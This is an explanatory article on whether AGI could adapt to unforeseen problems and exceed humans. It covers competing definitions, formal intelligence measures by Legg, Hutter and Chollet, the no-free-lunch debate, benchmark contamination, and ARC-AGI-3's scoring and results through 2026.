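# Could AGI adapt to unforeseen challenges and exceed human intelligence? The arguments, the evidence and the forecasts

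## What do people mean by AGI, adaptation and human-level intelligence?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across a wide range of cognitive work, unlike a program that does one job, such as playing chess. Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. People who discuss AGI usually expect it to cope with problems its designers never foresaw, and expect machines to surpass human intelligence after matching it.

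People have expected AGI to handle unforeseen problems for nearly as long as the term has existed. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, came up with it independently in 2001 as a title for a book by Ben Goertzel. In that book, AGI meant, among other things, systems that could learn to solve "new problems that they didn't know about" when they were built.

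People still disagree about what would count as AGI. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era." Days earlier, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "a very poorly defined term", according to the Hindustan Times article *GPT-6 Astra*. ARC Prize, the foundation behind one of the tests that OpenAI cited, said it was not claiming that the model is AGI, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Some of this disagreement is about evidence, but a good deal of it comes from people using the same term for different things.

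### Doing the work or learning it

Some definitions of AGI are based on work. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but does not specify which humans or how much counts as "most". The Forecasting Research Institute needed a definition precise enough to test forecasts against. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the institute's expert survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. Running the system may cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. The comparison is with professionals' performance in 2025, so the standard does not rise if workers improve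 by using AI.

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI*, point out that definitions of this sort can miss some things people count as intelligence, such as artistic creativity, that have no clear price. They also object to any definition that requires AI to have taken over the work in practice, because law or custom might prevent a capable system from being used.

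The other family of definitions is based on learning. *ARC-AGI Series*, from ARC Prize, defines AGI as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans, and so can adapt to problems that its developers did not anticipate. The foundation's co-founder François Chollet supplied the reasoning, along with a formal measure, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). A person who plays chess well must have learned it, so their skill is decent evidence of a general ability to learn. The same skill in a chess program is not, because its developers can give it as much skill as they like with training data or built-in knowledge, and the program may be unable to learn anything else.

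An employer might reply that it hardly matters how a system acquired its skills if it does the job. A system with enough training on every desk occupation might do most of that work despite learning badly, while a bright ten-year-old, who learns efficiently, could not do any professional's work. The two definitions agree only to the extent that ordinary jobs keep presenting new problems, because if such problems are frequent, a system that cannot learn will fall short of 90% of the tasks. Nobody has a good measure of how frequent they are, and a lot of the disagreement about AGI rests on guesses about their frequency.

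Some researchers instead define AGI by a list of mental abilities. *A Definition of AGI* requires the level of a well-educated adult across ten abilities. It gives GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, a score of 57%, with very uneven results across the abilities. Burnell and colleagues also list ten abilities, including learning, memory, reasoning and attention. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google has a more permissive standard. He thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models, which could attempt almost anything that people put into words. He told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that "we got AGI when we started to have language". Morris and colleagues had already argued that breadth without reliability is not enough.

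### Which humans?

"Human-level" has the same problem as "general". *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that the phrase has no fixed reference point because people differ so much in education, culture and access to tools. Results vary even on puzzles that need no schooling. In ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, which covers unfamiliar computer games, two of the ten people listed for one game completed every level and three completed only one level. In another game, nine of ten completed every level.

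Writers on AI tend to use one of four yardsticks, often without saying which.

The lowest standard is the median person, whom Burnell and colleagues would find by testing a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. The next is the professional, which is a much higher standard for skills that most people lack. An AI that drafts contracts badly could still beat the median adult, who cannot draft one at all, but it would need considerable skill to beat the median lawyer. Morris and colleagues compare AI only with adults who have the skill in question, and grade it at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of that group.

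A higher standard than the professional is the best living expert. Morris and colleagues use "superintelligence" for the top level of their scale, a system that outperforms every individual human on a wide range of tasks. But an AI could outperform every individual mathematician and still fall short of what mathematicians achieve together, let alone what all of humanity can do together. Other definitions compare AI with groups. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had spoken of superintelligence as more intelligent than all humans put together, and Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* reserves the word for something beyond the combined ability of many top experts.

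A system can outperform people at one task and fail at others, as a pocket calculator does with arithmetic. GPT-6 Astra's results are also uneven. On ARC-AGI-3, the set of games just mentioned, it needed fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It therefore passes the median-person standard on those games. Yet it scored 59.3% on a benchmark of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on one that tests whether a model can automate a multi-step workflow, as Business Standard reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. Neither of these two scores compares it directly with people, but they seem inconsistent with a definition that requires 90% of the tasks in every desk job.

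### New in what way?

Adaptation means successfully changing one's approach when a situation differs from what one was prepared for. How impressive that is depends on how the situation differs. Chollet borrows a test from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a robot has to walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make a cup of coffee. Suppose a household robot has practised in a few hundred kitchens.

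In the next one, the coffee machine is a familiar type, but the mugs are in a different cupboard and have a shape the robot has never met. This is a new instance of a known task. Machine-learning researchers say a system generalises when it performs well on cases that were not in its training data, and Chollet calls this modest form local generalisation, or robustness.

Now suppose the kitchen has no coffee machine. The robot has boiled water in a pan and strained tea through a sieve, but never to make coffee, so it would have to combine familiar steps in a new way. Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025) propose in *Learning by Analogy* that handling such cases requires breaking a task into simpler pieces that also occur elsewhere, then recombining them much as people do when they draw an analogy.

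Finally, suppose the kitchen tap runs brown because a water main has burst. None of the practice kitchens had this problem, and the robot's designers didn't foresee it. If the robot follows its recipe perfectly, it will make coffee no one should drink. It has to notice that the tap water it always relied on is no longer clean, and then look for bottled water, ask for help, or give up on making coffee. Chollet calls such situations "unknown unknowns". He distinguishes what is new only to the system from what is also new to its developers, because a developer who foresaw brown water could have written a rule for it.

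These boundaries are less firm than the kitchen example suggests. A robot that runs on a language model has, in effect, read thousands of news stories about burst water mains, so its training data may cover such an event even if its engineers never planned for one. Researchers call a situation out-of-distribution when it differs in kind from the training data, not merely when it is absent from it. Brown water could therefore be out-of-distribution for a robot that knows only kitchens but ordinary for one that has read the internet. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a practical check, used in designing its games, for whether two games really differ. If one program can solve both and is at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions joined together, the games are probably too alike.

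### How developers build and run current systems

The leading AI systems are built around large language models. Each model is an enormous collection of numbers, called weights, that turn an input into an output. Developers set the weights in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next word in a vast body of text, and a training program adjusts the weights slightly after each error. Predicting well requires knowing grammar and a great deal about the world.

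The next stage is reinforcement learning, which trains the model by rewarding successful outcomes. For example, the model attempts a programming problem many times, software checks the results, and training makes the steps that led to success more likely in future. Models trained this way can work on a problem at length before they answer. The ARC Prize Foundation credits that change with the first real progress on its original puzzles, on which models with only pretraining still did poorly in March 2026.

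A model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so working through an unfamiliar problem does not change them. The model can still learn from its context, meaning the text and images available to it at the time, such as instructions, documents and a record of what it has tried so far. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it lasts only as long as the context. Continual learning would instead let a system gain lasting skills from experience after its main training, without losing old ones.

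A model runs inside a harness, the software that supplies its inputs, stores its notes and connects it to tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. The harness can greatly affect performance. With the same weights, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 when the harness carried forward only the notes that the model saved, and 99.9% when the harness also preserved the model's reasoning from one move to the next.

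It seems fair to credit that gain to the model, since people also remember what they were thinking a minute ago. Other harnesses supply strategies that people devised. Before the release of ARC-AGI-3, researchers built harnesses while looking at a few of its public games, and ARC Prize then tried them on the others. With one such harness, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on a different game it scored 0% with or without the harness.

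Burnell and colleagues nonetheless recommend testing the whole system, including its tools, because people will use the whole system and developers often do not disclose where the model ends and the tools begin. They concede that this has an awkward result, which is a bit like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator.

### Why novelty is hard to test

To test whether a system can handle something new, a tester must know that the material is new to the system, which is hard to establish for models trained on much of the internet. Contamination occurs when a model's training data contains test material or close copies of it, and it can happen without any intent to cheat. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the common routes. Programs that collect web pages pick up a benchmark's own files, or blog posts and teaching materials that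 repeat its questions. Later training sets include items that closely resemble those in the benchmark. Some developers add test items on purpose.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) shows how much of a benchmark a model can memorize. The experimenters gave a pretrained model from the Chinese company Baidu one problem from HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, and let it keep writing after it had answered. It wrote out the next four problems in order, with the official solutions and a typing error from the original ("examble"). None of this was in its input. It reproduced 96% of the set's problems in this way. When the experimenters marked every reproduced item wrong, the model's HumanEval score dropped from 100 to below 4. Its average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among four models.

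That adjustment is harsh, since a model may well be able to solve a problem that it has also memorised. Two of the four models lost less than two points, so contamination on this scale is not universal. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) studied 47 public models on four benchmarks and found that contamination mostly raises all their scores together, so their ranking rarely changes. The ranking is therefore still useful for choosing between models, but judging whether a model can cope with novelty depends on its absolute score, which contamination inflates.

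*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a review of 55 studies which concluded that no method for detecting contamination is consistently reliable across all its types and all stages of training.

A test can also stop being new even if none of its questions leak. If its format is public, a developer can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the results, until the secret questions closely resemble puzzles the model has already seen. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this happened to its first two puzzle sets, by accident or design. While testing Google's Gemini 3, its staff saw the model refer to colours by the number code that ARC puzzles use, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor ARC. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation therefore made its private games different in kind from the 25 public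 ones. There are 110 private games, and the foundation lets only a handful of partners see half of them.

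## Must a general intelligence be able to handle what its designers did not foresee?

The argument that it must has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The world keeps producing situations that nobody listed in advance.
2. A system with a fixed stock of skills will fail in some of those situations.
3. A robustly general system copes with such situations by itself.
4. So a robustly general system must be able to acquire new skills.

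The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but each of them is plausible only on a particular reading.

### Testing the premises

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed defend the claim about unlisted situations, which they call the "big world hypothesis". In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview, Sutton argues that the world must be vastly more complex than any agent in it, because it contains many other agents. Every agent therefore relies on rough approximations and has to revise them when it reaches an unfamiliar part of the world. Javed applies this to the artificial data that companies generate for training. To train a drone to navigate by echolocation, like a bat, an expert would first have to work out what data to generate. Sutton and Javed have a commercial interest in the claim, because they founded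 a company to build systems that keep learning, but it is hard to see how anyone could list everything that other people might do.

But the claim shows very little on its own. Drivers got through a junction this morning without learning anything, even though nobody had listed that exact arrangement of cars in advance. The argument depends on situations that differ in kind from familiar ones, like the brown tap water in the kitchen example, and we can't work out from the size of the world how often those arise.

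A fixed skill can cover endless cases that nobody listed in advance if they share a structure, but it fails when the structure changes. Someone who knows long division can divide numbers that nobody has divided before. Chollet gives the example of a sorting program, proven correct, that can sort any list of numbers. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter use chess to illustrate what happens when the structure changes. If someone changed the rules, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him in 1997, would be useless until engineers reworked it.

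A fixed program can still acquire new skills. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best guess is always one. A program could count the results and switch to guessing two if the coins favour heads. Its instructions never change, but it ends up with a strategy that its author could not have chosen in advance. A language model can similarly learn from its context while its weights stay fixed. Sutton does not accept that this is real learning, because the weights never change. The argument above doesn't settle that dispute, since its conclusion requires new skills but not lasting ones.

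The premise that a general system copes by itself is the easiest to reject. A junior doctor who calls a consultant about a strange case is still useful. Developers can also update a system after each surprise. Javed assumes that the makers of self-driving cars do this by training a car in a simulator, finding where the simulator differs from real roads, and fixing the simulator. The car adapts only with its engineers' help. Quick, cheap updates might satisfy a customer who defines AGI by the work it does, but they would not satisfy someone who defines it by learning, as Chollet does.

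### Measuring ability across all environments

Legg and Hutter tried to turn the idea of coping with the unforeseen into mathematics. They began with psychologists' definitions of intelligence, many of which stress learning and adaptation. That emphasis makes sense, they argue, only if the environment may contain situations that nobody could have anticipated. In their set-up, an agent repeatedly takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. Its score is

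$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, or more exactly the rule it uses to choose each action based on everything that has happened so far, and $\Upsilon(\pi)$ (upsilon) is its "universal intelligence". The symbol $\mu$ stands for one environment, such as a game or a maze, and $E$ for the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The sum covers every environment in $E$.

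The term $2^{-K(\mu)}$ gives simple environments more weight. Each extra bit of description halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. A more complicated formula, $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$, fits the same four numbers but continues with 58. An agent that expects simple patterns will do well on this measure.

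Deep Blue would score badly on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence because it excels in one fairly complex environment, chess, and performs poorly in almost all others. They rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action. This learner picks the action with the best record 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random.

No one can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute $K$ in general. The weights also depend on the programming language the descriptions are written in. Legg and Hutter expect description lengths to differ little between reasonable languages, but a ten-bit difference changes a weight about a thousandfold. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. But some unequal weighting is unavoidable, because nobody can spread equal weight over infinitely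 many environments.

Because all the weights together add up to no more than 1, a finite list of environments carries almost the whole score. A designer with unlimited time could in principle prepare an agent for everything on that list, and the agent would only have to work out which environment it was in. So even on this very broad measure, preparation can replace a lot of learning if the prepared cases carry enough of the weight.

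### Measuring how efficiently a system learns

Chollet objects that a measure of performance cannot distinguish learning from preparation. A program that stores millions of situations, each with a good response, and looks up the nearest match could master any video game if its developers recorded enough play. He therefore measures how much skill a system gains from what it starts with and what it experiences. With some subscripts left out, his formula is

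$$I = \underset{T \in \text{scope}}{\text{Avg}} \left[ \omega_T \, \theta_T \sum_{C} P_C \, \frac{GD}{P + E} \right]$$

- $I$ is the system's intelligence over a *scope*, the set of tasks on which someone has chosen to judge it. $T$ is one of those tasks, and *Avg* takes the average over all of them.
- $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and $\omega_T$ is the value that the evaluator places on reaching it.
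- $C$ is a curriculum, a course of training that brings the system to that level, and $P_C$ is the probability of that curriculum. The sum covers all such curricula.
- $GD$ is generalisation difficulty, between 0 and 1. It is the share of the solution that is still missing after one combines what the system knew at the start with the shortest program that performs perfectly in training.
- $P$ stands for priors, the share of the solution that the system already holds before training. It also lies between 0 and 1.
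- $E$ is experience, the amount of relevant information that training offers and the system does not yet have, divided by the length of the solution.

Chollet measures all these amounts of information with Kolmogorov complexity, so his score, like Legg and Hutter's, cannot be computed exactly. But invented numbers make it easy to see how the score works.

In this example, two systems learn the same card game until they win 90% of the time. The shortest program that plays this well is 1,000 bits long. Both systems start with 200 of those bits, so $P$ is 0.2. Each practice game provides up to 80 useful bits that the learner lacks. The fast learner absorbs all of them and finishes after 10 games, having received 800 bits. The slow learner absorbs only 8 bits per game and needs 100 games. Chollet's formula counts all the useful information available to a learner, including what it fails to absorb,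 so the slow learner's total is about 7,600 bits. The example assumes a task value of 1, a generalisation difficulty of 0.5 and training that always succeeds. The third column is for a program whose developers wrote in the complete solution.

| | Fast learner | Slow learner | Pre-programmed player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Practice games | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| Priors ($P$) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
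| Experience ($E$) | 0.8 | 7.6 | 0 |
| Generalisation difficulty ($GD$) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Score, $0.9 \times GD/(P+E)$ | 0.45 | 0.058 | 0 |

The three players would tie on a leaderboard. On Chollet's measure, the fast learner scores nearly eight times as high as the slow one, and the pre-programmed player scores zero because it had nothing left to work out. On Legg and Hutter's measure, however, the pre-programmed player would do at least as well as the others in this game, since it loses no reward to learning, and would fall behind only in other environments.

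Chollet's measure makes adaptation a requirement by definition, so anyone who doubts that a general system needs to adapt will also doubt the measure. Chollet presents it as a useful target for research, not as the one true definition. For Legg and Hutter, adaptation is useful because an agent does not know which environment it will face.

Chollet's formula is hard to apply to language models because their pretraining could count as either priors or experience. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei* (2026), that pretraining lies somewhere between human evolution and human learning. The choice makes a big difference because $P$ cannot exceed 1, while $E$ has no upper limit. A model looks like a very slow learner if the trillions of words it was trained on count as experience, but it may look like a quick one if they count as priors,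 at least on tasks whose solutions were not in the text.

### No free lunch

Some researchers think that a truly general learner is impossible, and they usually cite the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert proved in the 1990s. Suppose a forager has four mushrooms, each either edible or poisonous, and has tested three. Of the 16 possible combinations, only two fit the test results, one with the last mushroom edible and one with it poisonous. If these two are equally likely, every method of guessing is right half the time. The theorem shows more generally that every learning algorithm performs equally well on cases it has not seen, when averaged over all possible problems with equal weight on each.

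Scientists often choose between methods by testing them on data they held back and keeping the one that does best. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, points out that if all problems are weighted equally, as in the theorem, keeping the one that does worst would work just as well. Nobody does that, which suggests that nobody believes all problems are equally likely. Wolpert doesn't either, and treats the equal weighting as a tool for proving things. He argues that an algorithm's performance depends on how well it fits the problems it actually meets.

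Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the exact condition for the related theorem about searching for the best solution. All search methods perform equally well on average only if the set of problems includes every reshuffling of each problem's answers, with each equally likely. If the set includes a world where all the red mushrooms are poisonous, it must also include every world where the same number of poisonous mushrooms is distributed differently among the colours. Igel and Toussaint think the problems people meet in practice are unlikely to satisfy this condition.

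### Are humans general?

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, apply the theorem to the debate about AGI. They argue that no system could be good at everything computable, and that humans are not general either. The chess champion Magnus Carlsen is brilliant compared with other people, but an ordinary computer can now play far better, and bats echolocate far better than people can. Goldfeder and colleagues think people feel general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. Chollet reports one such blind spot. People are surprisingly good at finding a short route through a set of points, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule of always going to the farthest point.

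Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans cannot. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills. They do not define "useful", and a system that has already practised something very similar will seem to learn fast, a weakness of measuring speed alone that Chollet tried to remove.

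Besides citing the theorem, they argue for specialisation on the grounds that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks gives each task almost none. That holds only if every task needs its own share. If learning one task helps with another, a broad system can spend the same effort on both. They accept that this sometimes happens, but warn that tasks can also interfere with each other. They conclude that the AI that folds proteins should not be the one that folds laundry, though they allow that a broad system could match the specialists if it developed specialised parts.

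None of this counts against the need to adapt. Goldfeder and colleagues reject the word "general" but make the ability to acquire new skills the centre of their own goal.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, offer evidence that tasks have a lot in common. Real data is full of patterns, many of them simple, whereas random data has almost none. At most one random string in 512 has a description even ten bits shorter than the string itself. The group took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays, rearranged them as images, and gave them to neural networks designed for pictures. Although the tables had nothing to do with pictures, the networks fitted the correct answers better than random answers. Language models also favoured simple number sequences, even before any training. The group concludes that one learner with a preference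 for simplicity can work in many fields.

Wolpert had already objected that earlier arguments of this kind assume a particular distribution of problems without deriving it. That is true, but Goldblum and colleagues support the assumption with measurements, which is enough for an engineer. Their evidence shows only that one type of learner can learn many subjects when it has data from each. It does not address how a trained system handles something unlike its training data, which they explicitly treat as a separate problem from the theorem.

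Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered LeCun in December 2025, after LeCun said on a podcast that there was no such thing as general intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis replied that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree. But he argued that the brain and large AI models are approximately Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and so could in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

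Goldfeder and colleagues respond that real brains have too little time and memory to handle more than a tiny fraction of possible problems. Another difficulty with the Turing machine argument is that a system able to run any program may not be able to find the right one. A home computer from the 1980s is also approximately a Turing machine, but it learns nothing until someone programs it.

Hassabis finds it remarkable that people invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering, though even Carlsen may play chess imperfectly. People have repeatedly mastered things that played no part in their evolution. They don't need to be good at every possible problem to do that, and neither would a general AI.

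### Could broad training make adaptation unnecessary?

A rival view accepts that the world is big but holds that a system trained on nearly everything employers pay for would seldom need to learn anything new at work. AI companies have spent heavily on something like this. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) describes a supply chain of firms that build practice environments where models learn to use a web browser or write financial models in Excel. Patel finds this hard to reconcile with the belief that a human-like learner is close, since such a learner would not need to practise those skills in advance.

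When Patel raised the point with him in 2026, Amodei answered that Anthropic trains on many tasks so that the model will generalise to others, rather than trying to cover every skill. He cited OpenAI's early language models as a precedent. GPT-1 was trained on a narrow collection of fiction and generalised poorly. After training on a broad sample of the web, GPT-2 could do things like continue a list of house sizes and prices, in effect making a rough statistical prediction, without having been trained on that exact exercise. Amodei expected reinforcement learning to generalise better in the same way as the range of tasks widened. He agreed that models need far more data than people do, but guessed that this probably doesn't matter.

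If he is right, broad training produces adaptation, and the original conclusion survives. He disagrees with Sutton about how to build a system that can adapt. The competing view is that a system could generalise weakly and still do nearly all valuable work, because so little of that work would fall outside its training. LeCun would refuse to call such a system intelligent, though it might still do the work. In The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*, he cites a paraphrase of the psychologist Jean Piaget, for whom intelligence is what you do when you don't know.

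A general intelligence could do without the ability to handle unforeseen situations only if those situations were rare in total, not just individually. If a job has 10,000 unusual situations and each comes up once in 50,000 tasks, any one of them seems negligible, but together they make up a fifth of the work. Even a small total causes trouble when a project depends on every step succeeding. If 2% of steps fall outside the system's training and it fails at all of those, it has only a 36% chance of completing a 50-step project.

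Failures must also do little damage. Suppose the system earns $10 for each routine task and loses $1,000 whenever it mishandles an unusual one. If 2% of tasks are unusual and it mishandles them all, then averaged over all tasks it earns $9.80 from routine work and loses $20 on unusual cases, so it would be better switched off. It could avoid most of that loss by passing unusual cases to a person, but it would first have to recognise them. Recognising them is easier than learning a new skill, but it is still a way of coping with novelty, and practice on familiar cases does not guarantee that the system can do it.

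Rare cases also have to stay rare, and they may not when people gain from finding them. OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Chollet recounts that within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, players below champion level found ways to beat it reliably. Those strategies can't have been common in its training, but they became common once thousands of people were looking for weaknesses. Fraudsters would have much the same incentive to find weaknesses in an AI that screens insurance claims. Its developers could keep retraining it, but coverage would then work only if they could add new cases faster than the fraudsters invented them.

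Research is even harder to cover in advance, because its purpose is to find out what nobody knows. In a lot of research, the methods seem mostly to repeat even though the results are new, so a system that had practised enough methods could combine them to solve a new problem. But combining familiar methods in a new way is already adapting, as the robot does when it makes coffee with a pan and a sieve.

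## Can AI work out the rules of an unfamiliar environment?

Nobody can calculate Chollet's measure of learning efficiency exactly, but testers can approximate it by giving people and machines an unfamiliar problem and seeing how much experience they need to solve it. Chollet's ARC-AGI tests do this with coloured grids. The first version appeared in 2019. When the third came out in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5%. By November, a model had scored 100%.

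### Puzzles with a hidden rule

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 shows a few pairs of grids. A hidden rule, different for each puzzle, turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), a technology company's account of its own experiment, gives the example of a rule that moves objects as if gravity were pulling them. The solver might see blue shapes scattered over the first grid of every pair and the same shapes lying along the bottom edge of the second. A single pair would also fit other rules, such as moving every shape down four rows, so the solver has to find a rule that fits all the pairs and then fill in every cell of the answer.

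People take about 30 seconds to solve an average ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about five minutes to solve one from ARC-AGI-2, which often applies several rules in sequence. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on that year's competition, two people tried the original private puzzles and scored 97% and 98%. At least two members of the public solved each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, out of at most ten who tried it.

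For years, AI systems did poorly on even the easier puzzles. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. OpenAI's o3, an early reasoning model, scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

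However, o3 had trained on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and researchers at Cognizant have since shown how much such practice can achieve. They trained a very small model only on ARC puzzles, without the broad training that lets a language model do other things. After about four hours on one chip, it had solved roughly 76% of the public test puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. It scored only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2, but other specialised systems have caught up on that test too. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner of the 2026 competition, a program that can run offline, scored 91.25% on private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, up from 24% for the previous year's winner.

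### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Only some of these controls work in any one game. An AI model is told that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, but not what winning involves.

One of the games has the code name tu93, chosen to reveal nothing about the game. It is a maze with guards and moving patrols, but new players don't know that. They have to find out which controls do anything, which patches of colour are walls or guards, and what ends the level. The first level of each game is easy and serves as a tutorial. Later levels combine what the player has learned so far. Of the 13 people who tried tu93 in ARC Prize's human tests, nine finished all nine levels.

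The designers tried to make the games unfamiliar to everyone. They used no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures, and no conventions such as green meaning "go". A player needs only basic ideas, such as that objects persist, that things fall and bounce, and that some objects pursue goals. The designers also tested the games with random play, and aimed for a random player to beat each level, apart from the tutorials, no more than once in 10,000 tries.

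### How the scoring works

A player's score depends on how many actions it takes to finish each level on its first attempt. An action is a key press or click that affects the game, and thinking is free. The paper *ARC-AGI-3* gives this rule for a single level:

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

Here $a$ is the number of actions the AI took and $h$ is the human baseline for that level. The paper's printed formula also squares the 1.15, which would allow a score of up to 1.32, but its text limits the score to 115%, and the version here follows the text. A level the AI doesn't finish scores zero.

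Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 5. Suppose the human baseline is 20 actions on every level, and an AI finishes four of the five:

| Level | Weight | AI's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 25 | 0.64 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 3 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 1.15 (limit) | 4.60 |
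| 5 | 5 | not finished | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 7.63. Dividing that by the total weight of 15 gives a game score of 50.9%. The score is also capped so that an AI can't make up for unfinished levels by playing the others faster. This AI finished levels with a combined weight of 10 out of 15, so it could not have scored more than 66.7%. The final result is the average score across all the games.

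The pseudonymous commenter momom2 objects that this rule makes the test nearly all-or-nothing, because it penalises any performance below the human baseline so heavily. A system that finished every level of every game with three times the baseline number of actions would indeed score only 11%. But early models did badly mainly because they mostly failed to finish the games at all. By July 2026, AI models had still solved only six of the 25 public games, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

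The human baseline has changed since the launch. It was originally the second-best player on each level, so one lucky run could set the standard. In April 2026 ARC Prize moved it to the median player. The paper, revised that month, specifies the "upper median" of the people who completed the level, which is the third-best when four or five people did. In September ARC Prize described the baseline as the median number of actions among those who completed the level. The two definitions can differ only when an even number of people finish. If four people took 20, 24, 30 and 50 actions, the ordinary median would be 27 and the upper median 30, which is slightly easier for an AI to beat. ARC Prize found that its April changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point, so they explain almost none of the later rise.

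More importantly, both versions leave out everyone who failed the level. In ARC Prize's counts for the public games, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. OpenAI estimates from the same records that the average human tester would score 48%. ARC Prize describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two people finished each one. An AI that scores 100% has therefore done much better than a typical human tester.

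### The rise from under 1% to 100%

Progress was slow at first. In the spring, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Most of the rise came between July and September. These are scores on the semi-private games, which the public cannot see:

| Model | 2026 | Standard harness | Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
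| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | – | 99.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

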